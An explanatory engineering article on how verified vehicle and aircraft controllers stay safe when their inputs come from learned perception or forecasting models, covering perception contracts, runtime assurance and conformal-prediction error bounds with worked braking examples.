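# Keeping a Verified Controller Safe When Its Inputs Come from a Learned Predictor

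## Why a proof about the controller does not cover the whole system

A control algorithm takes in measurements of a machine and its surroundings and sets the machine's actuators, for example to brake a car, move an aircraft's elevators or change a battery's charging rate. Some of these algorithms, called verified controllers, have a mathematical proof that the machine will stay out of danger. The method has moved well beyond textbook cases. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications of the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

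A proof about the controller usually assumes that its inputs are correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount. This assumption is harder to justify when the inputs come from a learned model, called the predictor, which the proof does not cover. A neural network that estimates distance from camera images may be accurate for months and then badly wrong in fog, and one that forecasts electricity demand may fail in the same way during a heat wave. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes the boundary between where learned perception works and where it fails as poorly characterised, unlike that of traditional sensors.

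### The plant, its state and the invariant set

In control engineering, the plant is the machine together with the part of the world it interacts with. Its state x is the list of numbers that, along with the control input u, determines the next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The controller is the rule that picks u.

The safe set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. That "yet" matters. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing, and it is going to. A useful guarantee therefore needs a smaller set, an invariant set: safe states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once it is inside. (Names vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the smaller one.)

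Take a car that approaches a stopped obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its brakes respond 0.5 s after the command and then slow it at 5 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes bite and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m. For any speed v and true distance d, define the slack

s = d − vτ − v²/(2b),

where b is the braking deceleration and τ is the part of the 0.5 s delay still to run. While the car cruises, s shrinks. Once the controller has commanded full braking, s stops changing: during the delay d and vτ fall at the same rate, and during braking d and v²/(2b) do. A controller that commands braking no later than the moment s reaches zero therefore brings the car to rest at the obstacle or short of it, and the states with s ≥ 0 form an invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary, without the delay, for their car and wall.

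### What "verified" means

Platzer writes a safety claim as P → [α]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of the system α. A missing assumption in P can make the claim false. His example is the claim that a bouncing ball dropped from height H stays between the ground and H. This is false as stated, because it doesn't rule out a ball thrown upwards or gravity that points the wrong way. The claim can be proved once P also requires zero initial velocity, positive gravity and, to keep the algebra short, a bounce that loses no speed.

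For the braking car, P must include at least the assumptions that the slack is not negative at the start, the obstacle does not move, the brakes deliver 5 m/s² within half a second, and the controller reads the true values of d and v. If any of these assumptions is false, the theorem does not apply.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state that a result proved about a model, together with assumptions that tie the model to the real machine, implies the same result for the real machine. They reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions. Of the category labels they assigned, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees, which is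 roughly the reverse of what one would want. Some perception assumptions are probably included in the modelling ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure measures what researchers write down rather than what their proofs need.

### An estimate of now, or a forecast of later

One of the two things a predictor can supply is an estimate of the present state. In the emergency-braking case in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), which is close to the car example above, a neural network estimates the distance to a cone in a blocked lane from a camera image, and the controller brakes based on that estimate. According to the paper, distances inferred from the size of an object's box in the image are unreliable at long range. If the focal length were 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall would fill 30 rows of the image at 50 m and just under 33 rows at 46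 m. An error of three rows would therefore change the estimated distance by about 4 m, at the range where the controller must decide whether to brake.

The other kind of input is a forecast. A car nearing a crossing needs to know where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and a controller that charges a building's battery overnight needs to know tomorrow's load. A second sensor can check an estimate of distance immediately because the true distance already exists, but nothing can check a forecast when it is made. The pedestrian may also change course on seeing the car slow down. Any error bound on a forecast must therefore come from its past record or from an assumption about behaviour. Even the case of the stopped obstacle involves a small forecast, that the obstacle will stay stopped.

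### The error enters before the check

Runtime assurance is a standard way to use a component that engineers cannot verify. The untrusted part, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action, and a small trusted part checks the proposal against the current state and either passes it or substitutes a safe one. Hobbs and colleagues write the trusted part as a function that takes the state x and the desired input and returns the actual input, as close to the desired one as safety permits. The Simplex architecture, which switches to a backup controller, is one version. In May 2016 such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), took over an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The safety argument does not depend on how the untrusted part works,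 so developers can retrain or replace that part freely.

The controller takes two inputs, but the proof covers bad values of only one. The other input, x, comes from a learned predictor.

Suppose the predictor overstates the distance by 4 m. When the controller reads 50 m and commands braking, the obstacle is 46 m away. The slack is −4 m and stays constant during braking, so at the moment of contact v²/(2 × 5) = 4, which gives v = √40, about 6.3 m/s or 23 km/h. The controller did what its designers proved it would do. A checker that read the same number would not have helped. At a reading of 52 m, it would have approved the proposal to keep cruising, although the true distance was 48 m, already too short to stop in.

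If the predictor overstates the distance by e metres and the car still has time to start braking, the impact speed is √(2be), whatever the original speed. The first metre of error adds the most to the impact speed. An error of 1 m already causes a collision at 3.2 m/s, half the speed that an error of 4 m causes. Understating the distance by 4 m only makes the car stop 4 m early, which is less serious, though early braking can endanger the driver behind. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) treats underestimated distance as a loss of performance and overestimated distance as a grave safety concern that calls for a strict maximum.

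Comparing the car's motion with the model does not reveal a constant error in the estimated distance either. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a verified distance-keeping rule for cars, describes a tool called ModelPlex that checks during operation whether the proved model allows the car to get from one observed state to another. This check detects brakes that are weaker than the model assumes. But a distance estimate that is always off by 4 m passes the check, because the estimated distance still shrinks at exactly the rate the model requires.

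Miao and colleagues measured how much can hang on the input alone. They ran three car-following and lane-keeping controllers on three simulated roads in six kinds of weather, 54 combinations in all. With true distances from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. With distances and lane positions from two neural networks, 9 were, all of them in clear weather. The researchers chose the other five weathers for being extreme, so 9 in 54 is no estimate of how often such a car would fail on ordinary roads. It does locate the fault, since nothing else changed between the two sets of runs. (The controllers themselves came from a racing competition, and the evidence that they are safe with perfect inputs is the 54 clean runs, not a proof.)

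A checker that depends on a camera can still be useful. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a rule-based emergency brake to a learned driving policy. The brake has its own object detector but takes its distances from the front camera that the policy also uses. Over 150 simulated scenes, the average number with at-fault collisions fell from 34 to 11, mostly because the brake responded to vehicles in plain view that the policy had often failed to brake for. Of the 12 at-fault collisions left in one set of runs, two were low-speed contacts in which the distance estimate had stagnated, and six involved obstacles that entered the brake's narrow detection corridor late or never. The brake had no way to correct its own distance errors. Scenes in which another car hit the braking car from behind also rose from 15 to 25. The team tuned the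 brake on the same 150 scenes, so the improvement may be overstated.

The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same problem with navigation data. They used separate integrity checks on the inputs so that a failed inertial system would not make the aircraft roll inverted and pull down into the ground. But *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) reports that published statements of the runtime-assurance guarantee assume a monitor that sees the true state, or an estimate with bounded random error. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, also finds that analyses of safety filters usually idealise the outputs of upstream modules, and it lists combining filter guarantees with perception uncertainty as an open challenge.

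A checker also cannot distinguish between states that produce the same observations, however well it is designed. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider two such states that need different actions. Suppose the car is 48 m from the obstacle in one state and 52 m in the other, but the reading is 52 m in both. If the checker permits cruising in 90% of cases at 52 m, where it is harmless, it also permits cruising in 90% of cases at 48 m, where it is unsafe. To permit cruising at 52 m and reliably prevent it at 48 m, the checker needs other information, such as a radar reading.

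The predictor's average accuracy is the wrong thing to judge, because some errors do not make the system unsafe. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) mentions a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and keeps a safe distance anyway. A 4 m error at 200 m is just as harmless. Conversely, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, partly because information about uncertainty can be lost at each boundary between sensor and action. For example, the controller receives "50 m" with no indication that the image was foggy. The controller needs an input contract, which is a stated condition on its input under which the proof still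 holds.

### Three kinds of guarantee

With such a condition in place, a designer can aim for guarantees of quite different strength. The strongest guarantees safety in every run, provided the predictor's error stays within a bound. If the predictor is never wrong by more than 4 m, and the controller allows for those 4 m, the car never hits the obstacle. Miao and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a correction step that computes a set of possible true states from each reading and acts on the riskiest. The theorem holds if the set always contains the true state. They learned the set from data, and the correction prevented failure in 33 of the 45 runs that had failed without it. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the set, so the theorem did not apply.

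A probabilistic guarantee allows for the bound sometimes failing and limits the chance of harm over a whole run. Wan and colleagues calculate this limit by adding up the probability that the checker permits an unsafe action at each decision, plus a residual risk in the design-time proof. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting an unsafe action, those chances add up to 3.6%. At 5% each, they reach 100% after 20 decisions, or two seconds, and the limit becomes useless. The real risk may be far lower, since camera errors tend to come in clusters, but a "95% accurate" predictor does not make a drive 95% safe. The probabilities also apply to conditions like those in which they were measured, and a change in those conditions, called distribution shift, can invalidate them. Li and colleagues complain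 that papers that express uncertainty only through fixed bounds often leave it unclear how much probabilistic assurance supports those bounds.

The third kind limits only cost. Suppose a battery controller uses a load forecast to charge overnight, and a theorem caps the bill at twice what it would have been with a perfect forecast. This cap is useful when a wrong forecast only wastes money. But it doesn't limit the states the system passes through, so without a separate constraint, the building could overload its grid connection even while the bill stays under the cap.

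## Stating what the controller needs from its input

A guarantee of safety in every run depends on a bound on the predictor's error. The bound should come from the controller, because the controller's proof determines how wrong an input can be before it does harm. A designer can work out the bound before anyone has trained a predictor. This involves fixing the invariant set, finding which inputs make the controller choose an action that keeps the system inside it, and requiring the predictor to output one of those inputs.

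### How much error a 5 m margin covers

Let D(v) = vτ + v²/(2b) be the braking car's stopping distance from speed v, so that its invariant set is d ≥ D(v). With a 5 m margin, the controller starts braking once the distance it reads falls to D(v̂) + 5, where v̂ is the speed it reads, and then keeps the brakes on. At 20 m/s, it starts braking at 55 m instead of 50 m.

While the true distance exceeds D(v), a wrong reading does no harm. If it is too low the car brakes early, and if it is too high there is still time for the next one. The reading that matters comes when the true distance equals D(v), because the car must then brake. Suppose the predictor overstates the distance by e_d and understates the speed by e_v. The controller reads a distance of D(v) + e_d, and it brakes if this is no more than D(v − e_v) + 5. The errors are therefore tolerable if

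e_d + D(v) − D(v − e_v) ≤ 5.

At a speed reading of 20 m/s, this becomes

e_d + 4.5e_v + 0.1e_v² ≤ 5.

The controller can tolerate a distance error of 5 m if the speed is exact, or a speed error of almost 1.1 m/s if the distance is exact. A specification that lists these as two separate tolerances is unsafe, because errors that are each within tolerance can together cause a crash. A car that reads 20 m/s while travelling at 21 m/s needs 54.6 m to stop, so the speed error uses 4.6 m of the 5 m margin and leaves 0.4 m for distance error. If the predictor also overstates the distance by 4 m, the car begins to brake 51 m from the obstacle, 3.6 m too late, and hits it at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

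Separate tolerances for distance and speed work if together they satisfy the inequality, as 2.7 m and 0.5 m/s do. That pair rules out some harmless cases, such as a distance error of 4.5 m with an exact speed. The tolerances also change with the state. At a reading of 30 m/s, an underestimate of 1 m/s uses 6.6 m, more than the whole margin. This all assumes that the controller checks its readings continuously. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks, which uses 2 m of the 5 m margin.

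### Conformance and correctness

The inequality splits the safety argument into two parts, one about the controller and one about the predictor. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a general rule for such splits. If one component is safe under an assumption p, and another component always satisfies p, then the two together are safe. Here the first component is the controller with the plant, the second is the predictor with its camera, and p is the input contract.

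A perception contract writes p as a map M. For each true state x, M(x) is the set of outputs that the predictor may give. Let h(x, e) be the output it actually gives in state x and environment e, where e stands for such things as light and weather. As before, f is the plant, and g is now the controller's rule. For an invariant set R, Miao and colleagues require two things of M:

- Conformance: for every x in R and every listed environment e, the output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
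- Correctness: for every x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

Safety follows by induction. If the current state x is in R, conformance guarantees that the reading is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is also in R.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every possible output, any predictor conforms, but some of those outputs will make the controller crash the car. If M(x) contains only the true value, correctness holds for any controller that is safe with perfect inputs, but no real predictor conforms. The hard part is finding an M between these extremes that satisfies both conditions.

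Correctness can be proved because it involves only M, the controller and the plant. The controller is a short program, the plant is a set of equations, and M can be a simple shape, so a solver can search for an allowed output that leads out of R and show that none exists. Conformance involves everything between the road and the network's output. Nobody has a formula for how low sun on wet asphalt changes the pixels, and *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about how the scene becomes an image. The network is also hard to verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that current tools handle only networks of modest size and do not cover the whole input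 space. Engineers therefore collect images, run the network and count how many outputs fall inside M, which means the main premise of the safety theorem is supported only by a sample.

### A lane-keeping contract

Hsieh and colleagues built such a contract for a simulated electric vehicle. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and further processing uses them to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A standard steering rule uses both. The car must stay within 2 m of the centre.

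The researchers divided the states within 1.2 m and 15° of perfect alignment into as many as 160 cells and fitted M separately in each. They used linear regression on at least 300 images per cell to estimate the network's typical output for each true value, accounting for any consistent bias. An optimiser then searched for the closest output to that typical value that would make the controller break the invariant, and M allows only outputs closer to the typical value than that. Correctness holds by construction, and the researchers confirmed it by running CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, on code with M in place of the network.

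The environments were straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division into cells, more than 90% of test outputs fell inside M in several cells, and the share rose when the team tested on two-lane roads only. The share fell sharply in a band of cells that included the lane centre, because the invariant required a measure of tracking error never to grow from one step to the next. A car that is already perfectly placed can meet this requirement only with perfect readings. The proof therefore does not cover a well-centred car, although such a car is in little danger. When the team changed the error measure, the band moved accordingly.

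The 90% is also not a probability of safety, because Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and conditions uniformly, and vehicles don't encounter them uniformly in real driving. There is some evidence that contracts can hold beyond the training images. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) automatically generated contracts for a lane-tracking vehicle and a robot that follows crop rows, and they report that the contracts generalised well to images gathered while the systems were running.

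### A landing contract that chooses its own environments

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with a wide range of environments and narrowed it until a proof succeeded, whereas the lane-keeping team fixed the environments in advance. The simulated aircraft begins 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3° towards the runway. A network locates known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts these to the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must pass through a series of progressively smaller boxes or abandon the approach. The intensity of the ambient light and the angle of the sun define the environment.

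The algorithm samples images over the whole range and fits M to them, with a radius in each state large enough to contain a chosen share of the predictor's outputs. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if the predictor gave any output in M. If some of those positions lie outside the boxes, it removes the environments with the largest errors, splits the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again. If all the reachable positions at some moment lie outside the boxes, it reports a counterexample.

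For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. The environments it kept form an irregular region. Normal light has an intensity of 1.0, and the algorithm removed most conditions below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles but with light intensity between 0.4 and 0.6, the network worked reliably. A separate limit for each factor would describe this region badly, for much the same reason that separate limits on speed and distance did not work for the braking car.

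Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples, so roughly one output in 13 fell outside M, whereas the theorem requires that none do. They also fitted M to such samples, and a fit usually looks slightly better on its own data than on new data. In fresh simulations of 30 approaches under the surviving conditions, 98.6% of outputs fell inside M and every approach stayed within the boxes, although one left the region the algorithm had computed as reachable. Of 10 approaches under the discarded conditions, 8 failed. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

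For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it failed.

The same team applied the method to a drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. The predictor was so sensitive that they aimed for only 70% conformance, and they measured 72.4%. All 20 flights under the surviving conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe. More than a quarter of the sampled outputs fell outside M, so it is hard to call this a proof about the real predictor. The contract was still good at separating the conditions in which the drone could fly safely from those in which it could not. An output outside M need not cause a crash, because M excludes many harmless outputs.

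### Assumptions derived without the predictor

Păsăreanu and colleagues instead left the network out of the analysis. They studied an aircraft that taxis along the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and keep its heading within 35° of the line's direction.

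In the simplest version, the team divided position into three bands (left, centre and right) and heading into three ranges, giving nine possible readings. They modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite-state machine that changes state with each command. With correct readings, the machine never reaches an error. They then let the readings take any value and traced backwards from each error to the readings that lead to it. Excluding exactly those readings gives the weakest assumption, which a predictor satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled system safe.

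Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points further right, so only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine readings make the controller turn left, so the assumption allows all three, although only one of them is true. One of the others, "in the centre, pointing right", may be wrong by several metres but still produces the correct command. If position and heading errors are treated as independent, as in the team's model, the error rates measured for TaxiNet imply that the network gives the true reading in this state about 31% of the time and one of the three allowed readings about 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time, its reading leads to an unsafe command.

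A condition of this kind refers to the true state, so a tester with labelled images can check it, but nobody can check it on the taxiway, where the true state is unknown. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a second assumption that mentions only the sequence of readings. It is stricter, since it must exclude any sequence that could end in an error. It is usable only because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands alone determine where it is. A real aircraft is less predictable. The assumption is small enough to run as a monitor. It has 7 states for a 99-state system model, and 301 states for a 92,709-state model in which the team divided position into 101 bands.

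Perception contracts have the same problem in operation, because M is indexed by the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the map, as the correction step of Miao and colleagues does, to get a set of possible true values from each reading. On the paper's test data for a landing drone, the set excluded the true value less than 0.2% of the time.

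*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by the same group, reports TaxiNet's accuracy on 11,108 images. The network put the aircraft in the right position band for 62.39% of the images and in the right heading range for 69.99%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates of this kind to model the system in PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely a system is to behave in a given way. In this model, the system with the monitor never left the taxiway or turned too far. But the probability of violating the stricter assumption, at which point the monitor aborts the run, approached 1 as the run got longer. This happened with both versions of the network they tried, though much more slowly with the more accurate one. The aircraft therefore eventually stops relying on its camera, and something else has to take over.

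The two approaches suit different stages of a project. A team can derive a weakest assumption before it has a network and use it as a requirement, as the industrial partner in the taxiing study is doing. The assumption also stays valid when the team retrains the network. But it may be too strict for any available network to meet, and the analysis needs a finite model, which grows quickly as the divisions get finer. A contract fitted to an actual predictor allows for that predictor's biases and comes with a measured conformance. If the team retrains the predictor, the correctness proof still holds because it refers only to M. However, the team must measure conformance again and may have to fit a new M.

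### Who chooses the environments

A perception contract covers only the environments on its list, and an algorithm that removes bad environments can remove only those that somebody included. Miao and colleagues assume that experts in the field name the factors that matter most. The landing contract lists two, light intensity and sun angle. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis of fog and rain, but the published contract would not cover an aircraft that has a dirty lens or approaches a runway with worn paint.

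There may be no complete list of what the controller needs from its input. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define safe emergency braking by an invariant set of known states. A proof over those states does not cover any others, and Rueß and Burton argue that a car on public roads operates in an open context, which changes over time and which nobody can specify fully.

The weakest assumption only partly avoids this difficulty. It restricts the predictor's outputs whatever the weather, which is useful for a monitor, but estimating how often the predictor will comply requires error rates, and those are measured on images taken in particular conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) contains separate counts for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions, and a single table combining them would not describe either condition accurately.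 For one position of the aircraft, the network gave the correct reading 475 times in bright conditions and one particular wrong reading 39 times. In the dark, it gave the correct reading 125 times and that same wrong reading 765 times.

The 2025 method keeps a separate table for each condition and looks for a limit ε on the chance of an error in one step. If the system meets this limit now and makes no error, it must also meet it at the next step, whichever of the listed conditions applies. The chance of an error within n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, even if the light changes during those steps. This bound doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs, but there is still no table for a condition in which nobody collected images.

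*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives the list through its analysis. An operating design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The paper's contract replaces the invariant set with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that must keep falling for every output in M. The contract therefore establishes that the aircraft stays out of danger and converges to its intended path. Li, Ji and colleagues applied it to automated landing, using rendered and Google Earth images. The method still needs environments that a finite set of numbers can describe, and someone has to choose those numbers.

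The operator also has to know whether today's conditions are on the list. For the landing contract, the operator can calculate the sun's angle from the time, the place and the runway's direction. But light intensity is a simulator setting, and someone would have to establish what a setting of 0.6 looks like from a cockpit before a pilot could rely on the contract.

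## Measuring how wrong the predictor can be

The braking car's contract allows errors in distance and speed that together use at most 5 m of margin. The two figures that usually come with a trained network are not enough to determine whether a particular predictor stays within that limit, so its errors have to be measured.

One measure is the predictor's average error on test images. An average of 0.5 m could mean that the predictor is always wrong by 0.5 m, or that it is exact on 99 images out of 100 and wrong by 50 m on the other. The average guarantees only that at most 10% of the errors are 5 m or more, since a larger share would push it above 0.5 m. Assuming that the errors are normally distributed would give a much smaller percentage, but that assumption is least reliable for the large, rare errors that cause crashes.

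The other figure is the network's own confidence. Many models output a range along with the estimate, such as one meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing such ranges on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and the remaining life of turbofan engines. Even when the test data came from the same conditions as the training data, the ranges from a neural network trained to output 95% limits contained the true value only 90% of the time on average, and those from a decision-tree model trained to do the same only 81%. The four methods that used conformal prediction each averaged 96%.

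### From recorded errors to a bound

Conformal prediction turns errors on recorded cases into a bound with a stated probability. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score, which is a single number that gets larger as the prediction gets worse.
2. Run the finished predictor on K calibration cases that played no part in its training, and compute the score for each.
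3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score ranked ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where δ is the allowed failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up.

The score of a new case will be no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the braking car, a suitable score is how much of the margin the errors use up when the car must brake, e_d + D(v) − D(v − e_v). Suppose a team drives 999 approaches with a reference instrument on board and allows a failure probability of 0.01. The rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is 4.2 m, the errors on a new approach will use up no more than 4.2 m with probability 99%, so the 5 m margin is enough. If that score is 6 m, the team needs a larger margin or a better predictor.

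This works because the new approach's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 recorded scores, as long as nothing sets the new approach apart from the recorded ones. It exceeds the 990th smallest recorded score only if it lands in one of the ten highest places, which has a 1% chance.

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* that the method makes no assumption about the shape of the underlying distribution. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it requires no model of the predictor either. If the predictor is bad, the bound is still valid but too large to be useful.

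Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Successive camera frames from one approach look much alike, so 999 frames from ten approaches are not 999 independent cases. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect on the turbofan data, where each engine supplies many records. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, a simple conformal method with a 95% target covered 96% of records from new engines. When they instead picked calibration records at random, many came from engines the model had trained on, and coverage fell to 90%. The model predicted those engines more accurately than new ones, which made the calibration errors too small.

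The calibration runs should also use the controller that will rely on the bound. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that other road users or robots may change their behaviour once a controller starts keeping a larger distance from them. The errors recorded earlier would then come from behaviour that no longer occurs.

### How many runs it takes

If the required rank is greater than K, no score has that rank, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs at least 1/δ − 1 runs. For a failure probability of 1%, that means 99 runs, and the bound is the largest error among them. For a failure probability of one in a million, it means 999,999 runs.

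The number of runs required grows quickly for a forecast, which has to be right at several future moments. Suppose a predictor gives a pedestrian's position at 20 time steps. Lindemann and colleagues compute a separate bound for each step, with a failure probability of δ/20, so that the probabilities add up to δ. If δ is 0.01, each step gets 0.0005. With 999 runs, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9995, which rounds up to 1,000. This exceeds the number of runs, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 1,999 runs, and with exactly 1,999, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there.

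Scoring each run by its largest error over all 20 steps works better. Each run again gives one number, the rank goes back to 990, and the bound covers all the steps together. The advantage is greater for longer runs. Splitting a 1% failure probability over an hour of decisions, at ten a second, would take about 3.6 million one-hour runs.

A bound based on the largest error over all steps is much too wide for the first few, because forecasts usually get worse further ahead and the largest error tends to come from the last step. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore multiply the error at each step t by a weight α_t before taking the maximum. If the ranked score is C, the bound at step t is C/α_t. They choose the weights on a separate part of the calibration data, because weights fitted to the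 same runs that set the bound would break exchangeability.

They tested this on simulated pedestrians, with forecasts up to 2.5 seconds ahead in 20 steps and a 95% target. The weighted bounds contained the whole path in 95.6% of cases. Splitting the failure probability across the steps gave 99.5%, but only because its bounds were much larger than necessary. With roughly 600 calibration paths, a split over 20 steps has to use the largest recorded error at every step, so a few badly predicted pedestrians determine all the bounds. The weights shrank the bounds less on forecasts of an F-16's altitude, where extreme errors were less pronounced. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) uses a simpler correction that needs no extra calibration data, dividing each error by the largest error at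 the same step in the training data.

A maximum over recorded steps still doesn't cover the times between them. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers those times by using a known limit on how fast the object can move. If a pedestrian walks no faster than 2 m/s and the system records positions eight times a second, no moment is more than 1/16 of a second from a recording, so an allowance of 0.125 m is enough.

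### What the 99% averages over

The 99% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a team might collect. The bound from any one set of 999 runs may cover more or less than 99% of future runs. If the runs are independent and no scores are tied, that bound's coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − m and m, where m is (K+1)δ rounded down. In the example this is Beta(990, 10), which has a mean of 0.99, but about 46% of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 99% of future runs.

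The shortfall is usually small, with coverage of at least 98.4% in 95% of calibration sets. Binny and Dixit use this form of the guarantee because a real system normally reuses one dataset for all its future predictions. A team that wants at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence can take the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

The difference between average coverage and coverage at a given confidence matters more with fewer runs. Using the largest of 99 errors as the bound gives 99% coverage on average, but we can be 95% confident only that coverage is at least 97%. Reaching 99% coverage at that confidence takes at least 299 runs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) concludes that coverage varies too widely with small calibration sets for the average guarantee to be a useful guide.

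The 99% is also an average over cases. If rain makes up 1% of the data, a 99% bound can fail in every rainy case and still meet its guarantee. In the example, nine calibration runs have errors above the bound, and all nine may have been in rain. That would be extreme, but milder versions are common. On the turbofan data, with whole engines set aside and no change in conditions, another conformal method covered 95% of records overall but only 85% in the worst band of remaining life.

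The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Ranking rainy runs only against other rainy runs gives a bound that holds in rain, but 999 ordinary runs would include only about ten rainy ones, and the lowest failure probability that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11. A finite 99% bound for rain needs 99 rainy runs. Collecting them would take nearly 10,000 runs if the team left the weather to chance, so it has to seek out rain deliberately. As with the environments in a perception contract, somebody has to choose the groups, and the car has to detect which one it is in. Lawal and colleagues note that no method can avoid this by guaranteeing coverage for every individual input from finite data.

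Groups can also depend on the state of the machine. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note that camera images may blur at high speed and that reflections at particular angles may affect lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Their algorithm divides the possible states into regions, each with its own error bound, while keeping the failure probability for the whole run within a set limit. It then computes which states the system could reach under those bounds, much as the landing analysis did. They tested it on a standard control problem, in which a car with a camera must climb a hill, and on a tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than those from the time-weighted method of Cleaveland and colleagues.

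### Proofs about the network itself

Neural-network verification can produce a bound with no failure probability. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property the output must have. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the property might be that the estimated distance stays within 1 m of the true one. The verifier works through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. If the final limits are too loose to prove the property, it splits the set into parts and tries again. It stops when it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

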